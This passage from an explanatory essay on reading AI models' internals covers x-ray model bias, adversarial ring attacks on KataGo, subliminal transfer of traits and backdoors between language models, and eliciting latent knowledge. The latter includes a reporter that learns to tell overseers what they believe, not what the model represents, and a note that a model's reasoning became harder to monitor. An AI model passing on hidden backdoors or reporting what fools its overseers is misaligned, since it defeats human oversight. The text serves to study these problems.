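Some of the racial gap may have a simpler cause, which is the use of one threshold for groups whose scores differ. Suppose a model flags every patient who scores 0.5 or more. In one group, healthy patients score between 0.1 and 0.4, and ill patients between 0.6 and 0.8. In the other group all scores are 0.2 higher, so healthy patients score between 0.3 and 0.6. Every ill patient still scores higher than every healthy patient in the same group, but the model raises false alarms in the second group. A threshold of 0.7 for that group would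 prevent them.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in real data. The researchers tested 117 chest x-ray models at each of two hospitals. None showed a significant racial difference in how well it ranked patients, but at one hospital 107 showed a significant difference in false alarms, typically 12 more per hundred x-rays without the condition. The pattern appeared even when the model's image network had random weights, so it does not depend on anything the network learned. The researchers did not test separate thresholds as a remedy, and setting them by race would raise other objections.

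Tests revealed all these gaps even though nobody knew which signs the models used. But a hospital can compare only groups it has recorded, which is why Gichoya and colleagues want image collections to include patients' self-reported race. Knowing the signs would help most when a hospital buys a model from elsewhere. If people knew that a model relied on the settings of one hospital's x-ray machines, they could predict that a correction made there would fail at a hospital with different machines.

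### A blind spot in Go programs

Racial gaps show up in averages because they affect many patients, but a rare fault can stay hidden through years of ordinary use, as one did in the best Go programs. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time. They used about 14% of the computation that had gone into KataGo. Their program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting where KataGo is far stronger than any human player. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, their program still won 72% of 50 games.

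The attacker loses to human amateurs but beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A Go expert on the team learned the method from records of the games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

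Tseng, McLean and colleagues conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024) that Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to handle. KataGo's developer suggested that the network judges whether a group is safe by a local method that breaks down on large groups. To illustrate, suppose a network counts a stone as safe if the next stone along is safe. This can work in a chain, because the network can check the stone at the end. But in a ring, which has no end, the network could count every stone as safe because of its neighbour, even when the opponent is one move from capturing them all.

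KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. This seemed to work at first, and the original attacker won none of 50 games against one of the new versions. After further training, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network, which was now using more search. Tseng and colleagues then tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. One trained the program and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board directly. In each of these tests, the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move.

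| Defence | Games won by a new ring attack |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer instead of convolution | 78% |

The transformer's result makes it unlikely that convolution causes the problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against itself may never learn to exploit its own mistake. The defences did make attacks harder. Another attacker won 81% of games against the program from the nine-round defence, but only 4% when that program searched eight times as many positions. People, however, barely notice the differences between the rings and defend against all of them equally well.

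Here the Go networks lacked a human concept, whereas the x-ray networks had picked up signs that experts couldn't see. A person who listed everything in KataGo's activations might not notice that rings were missing. Wang and colleagues found a few sets of activations that differed between a ring and the same position with one stone changed, but they knew where to look only because of the attack. Players had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone being known to exploit the flaw. An automated search for weaknesses found it, so this case mainly supports more thorough testing.

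Reading KataGo's representation might have helped more after the first repair. The 50 games without a loss suggested that KataGo had learned about rings in general, but it had probably learned only some kinds of ring. A person who could read the representation could have seen which it had learned before anyone trained a new attacker.

### Traits hidden in training data

Developers often train one language model on text written by another, after removing anything unwanted from the text. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that traits may still pass to the second model, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, in which a "teacher" model gets an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. The researchers train a "student" model on the numbers, which don't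 mention cats. When asked about its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect appeared in models from OpenAI and in the public models Qwen and Gemma.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the teacher and student starting with the same weights. A model with a single weight *w* can illustrate the explanation. Suppose the numbers it writes depend on 2*w* and its preference for cats depends on 3*w*, and both copies start at *w* = 1. Training the teacher to prefer cats raises its *w* to 1.5, which also raises 2*w* from 2 to 3. A student that learns to match the 3 has to raise its own *w* to 1.5, so its preference for cats rises from 3 to 4.5. In a different model whose preference depended on −3*w*, matching the same numbers would reduce the preference for cats.

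In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) examined how far the effect depends on a shared start. They used Pythia, a family of small public models available in versions with different starting weights and different orders of training data. They trained teachers to favour an animal, then trained students on numbers the teachers wrote. Control students learned from numbers written by a teacher with no such preference. The table gives the share of runs in which a student was more likely than every control to name the animal, and the typical increase in probability in those runs.

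| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Models therefore don't strictly need to share starting weights for the effect to occur, but in Pythia it is far weaker when they don't. The medians leave out the runs that didn't beat every control, so the typical effect between different models is even smaller. The contrast was less sharp in a second model family, OLMo, where the effect was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 when both the starting weights and the training text differed. Tang and colleagues also found the effect when they trained all of Pythia's weights, which is evidence against it being an artefact of LoRA, a method that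 trains only a small set of added weights.

The data may contain a trace that people could find. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with the same frequencies. In Pythia these lists kept 40–92% of the effect, and in OLMo 5–36%. Earlier experiments on chat models had suggested the opposite. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal. Where the frequencies carry the trait, a program could detect that a teacher writes some numbers unusually often, but nobody could tell from this that the student will favour cats.

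It is easy to test a student for a favourite animal once someone thinks to ask, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that backdoors can also pass from model to model in this way. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so ordinary tests will miss it unless they happen to include the trigger. The paper also describes a way to identify the new trait without access to the training data, by comparing the changes that training made to the student's weights with directions that stand for words in the original model. People could therefore find a trait in the weights after failing to see it in the text. Like the Jacobian lens, the method will probably work less well for traits that no word describes.

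### Reports that match what people believe

Christiano, Cotra and Xu explained in 2021 why the simpler approach of training a model to report on itself may fail, and called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what will happen there, while people watch through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The people would see nothing wrong, but the system's activations might represent the theft, because the system has to predict what the thief does.

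Suppose the developers add a part called a reporter to the network, which answers the question "Is the diamond there?" from the activations. They train it on answers from people who watch the camera. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) summarises two things the reporter might learn. A "direct translator" reports what the activations represent, and a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the camera.

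| What happens | Diamond there? | Person watching | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Plain theft | no | no | no | no |
| Theft with a fake picture | no | yes | no | yes |

If the training data contain only the first two cases, both reporters get a perfect score, so training doesn't favour the translator. Labelling mistakes make this worse. If 10 of 1,000 training cases are thefts with a fake picture, people will label them wrongly. The translator then matches 990 labels and the simulator matches all 1,000, so training favours the simulator.

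Ordinary tests can't distinguish the two reporters, because the tester would need the right answers in the cases that fool people. The developers can stage thefts, but only with tricks they have already thought of. Reading the activations could help more here than in the Go case, where anyone could see who had won.

One proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translating the system's concepts is simpler than simulating a person. Whether this works depends on how far those concepts differ from ours. The translation is simple if the system has something close to "diamond", but if it represents the vault in some unfamiliar way, translating could be harder than predicting what a guard will say.

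Another proposal does without human answers. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a direction in a language model's activations that gives consistent answers to a statement and its denial:

*p*("the diamond is there") + *p*("the diamond is not there") ≈ 1

The method also requires the answers to be confident, since 0.5 for both would satisfy the equation. It can find directions related to truth without anyone labelling what is true. But a guard's beliefs are usually consistent too, so a direction for "what the guard believes" could pass the same test.

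*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) made the problem measurable. Its models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. If a model still represents the right answer in Bob's prompts, people could recover it even when the model gives the wrong one. Simple probes usually recovered it. This is encouraging, but the researchers had built in the mistakes and knew the right answers, and a model that learns to simulate people on its own may be organised differently.

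*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes another approach. Developers train a model to meet the standards of evaluators who vary in how well they can check its work, then ask it to meet the standard of an ideal evaluator. In the vault example, the model's concept of an ideal evaluator might be someone who knows whether the diamond is there, or it might be someone with a sharper camera, whom a better fake would still fool.

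*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) is more pessimistic. It gives the example of an AI weather reporter whose developers can measure rain and temperature but not sunshine. Their feedback can't directly depend on whether the sun was shining, so it can't directly reward honest answers about sunshine. This is a serious objection to relying on feedback alone. If people could read the system's representation of sunshine, they could compare its answers with that representation, although they would first have to identify it correctly.

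No method yet guarantees an accurate translation of a model's concepts into human language. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders may also be inaccurate, since their training began with summaries written to sound like a model's thoughts. Developers also read the reasoning that models write out, but in September 2026 OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

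### When people can read the model

Defenders of unreadable models can point out that researchers found the racial gaps by comparing error rates and the Go flaw by training an attacker, not by reading a network. Readable inputs can also carry hidden signals. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn a patient's race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Doctors understand heart rate and blood pressure, but a model that adds them up may still treat groups differently, even if none of its terms mentions race. Someone would have to test the model on each group to find out.

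People may also misread a model. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and Goldstein (2018) ran randomised experiments in which 3,800 participants saw predictions from models that behaved identically but looked different. Some models used few inputs and others many, and some showed their inner workings while others were black boxes.

In a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting what it would do, so it was readable in the sense used here. But they were no better at following its advice when the advice was good. Participants who could see a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them. For example, a model might add a fixed amount for each bathroom and so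 price a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms far too high. A person who sees only the final price may find it absurd, while one who is following the calculation may just check the arithmetic.

The result gives reason to doubt that a radiologist would reliably correct a concept bottleneck model dozens of times a day. It is weaker evidence about the kind of review that exposed the asthma rule. There, expert doctors examined the rule itself before any hospital used it, and they could take as long as they liked to judge whether it made medical sense.
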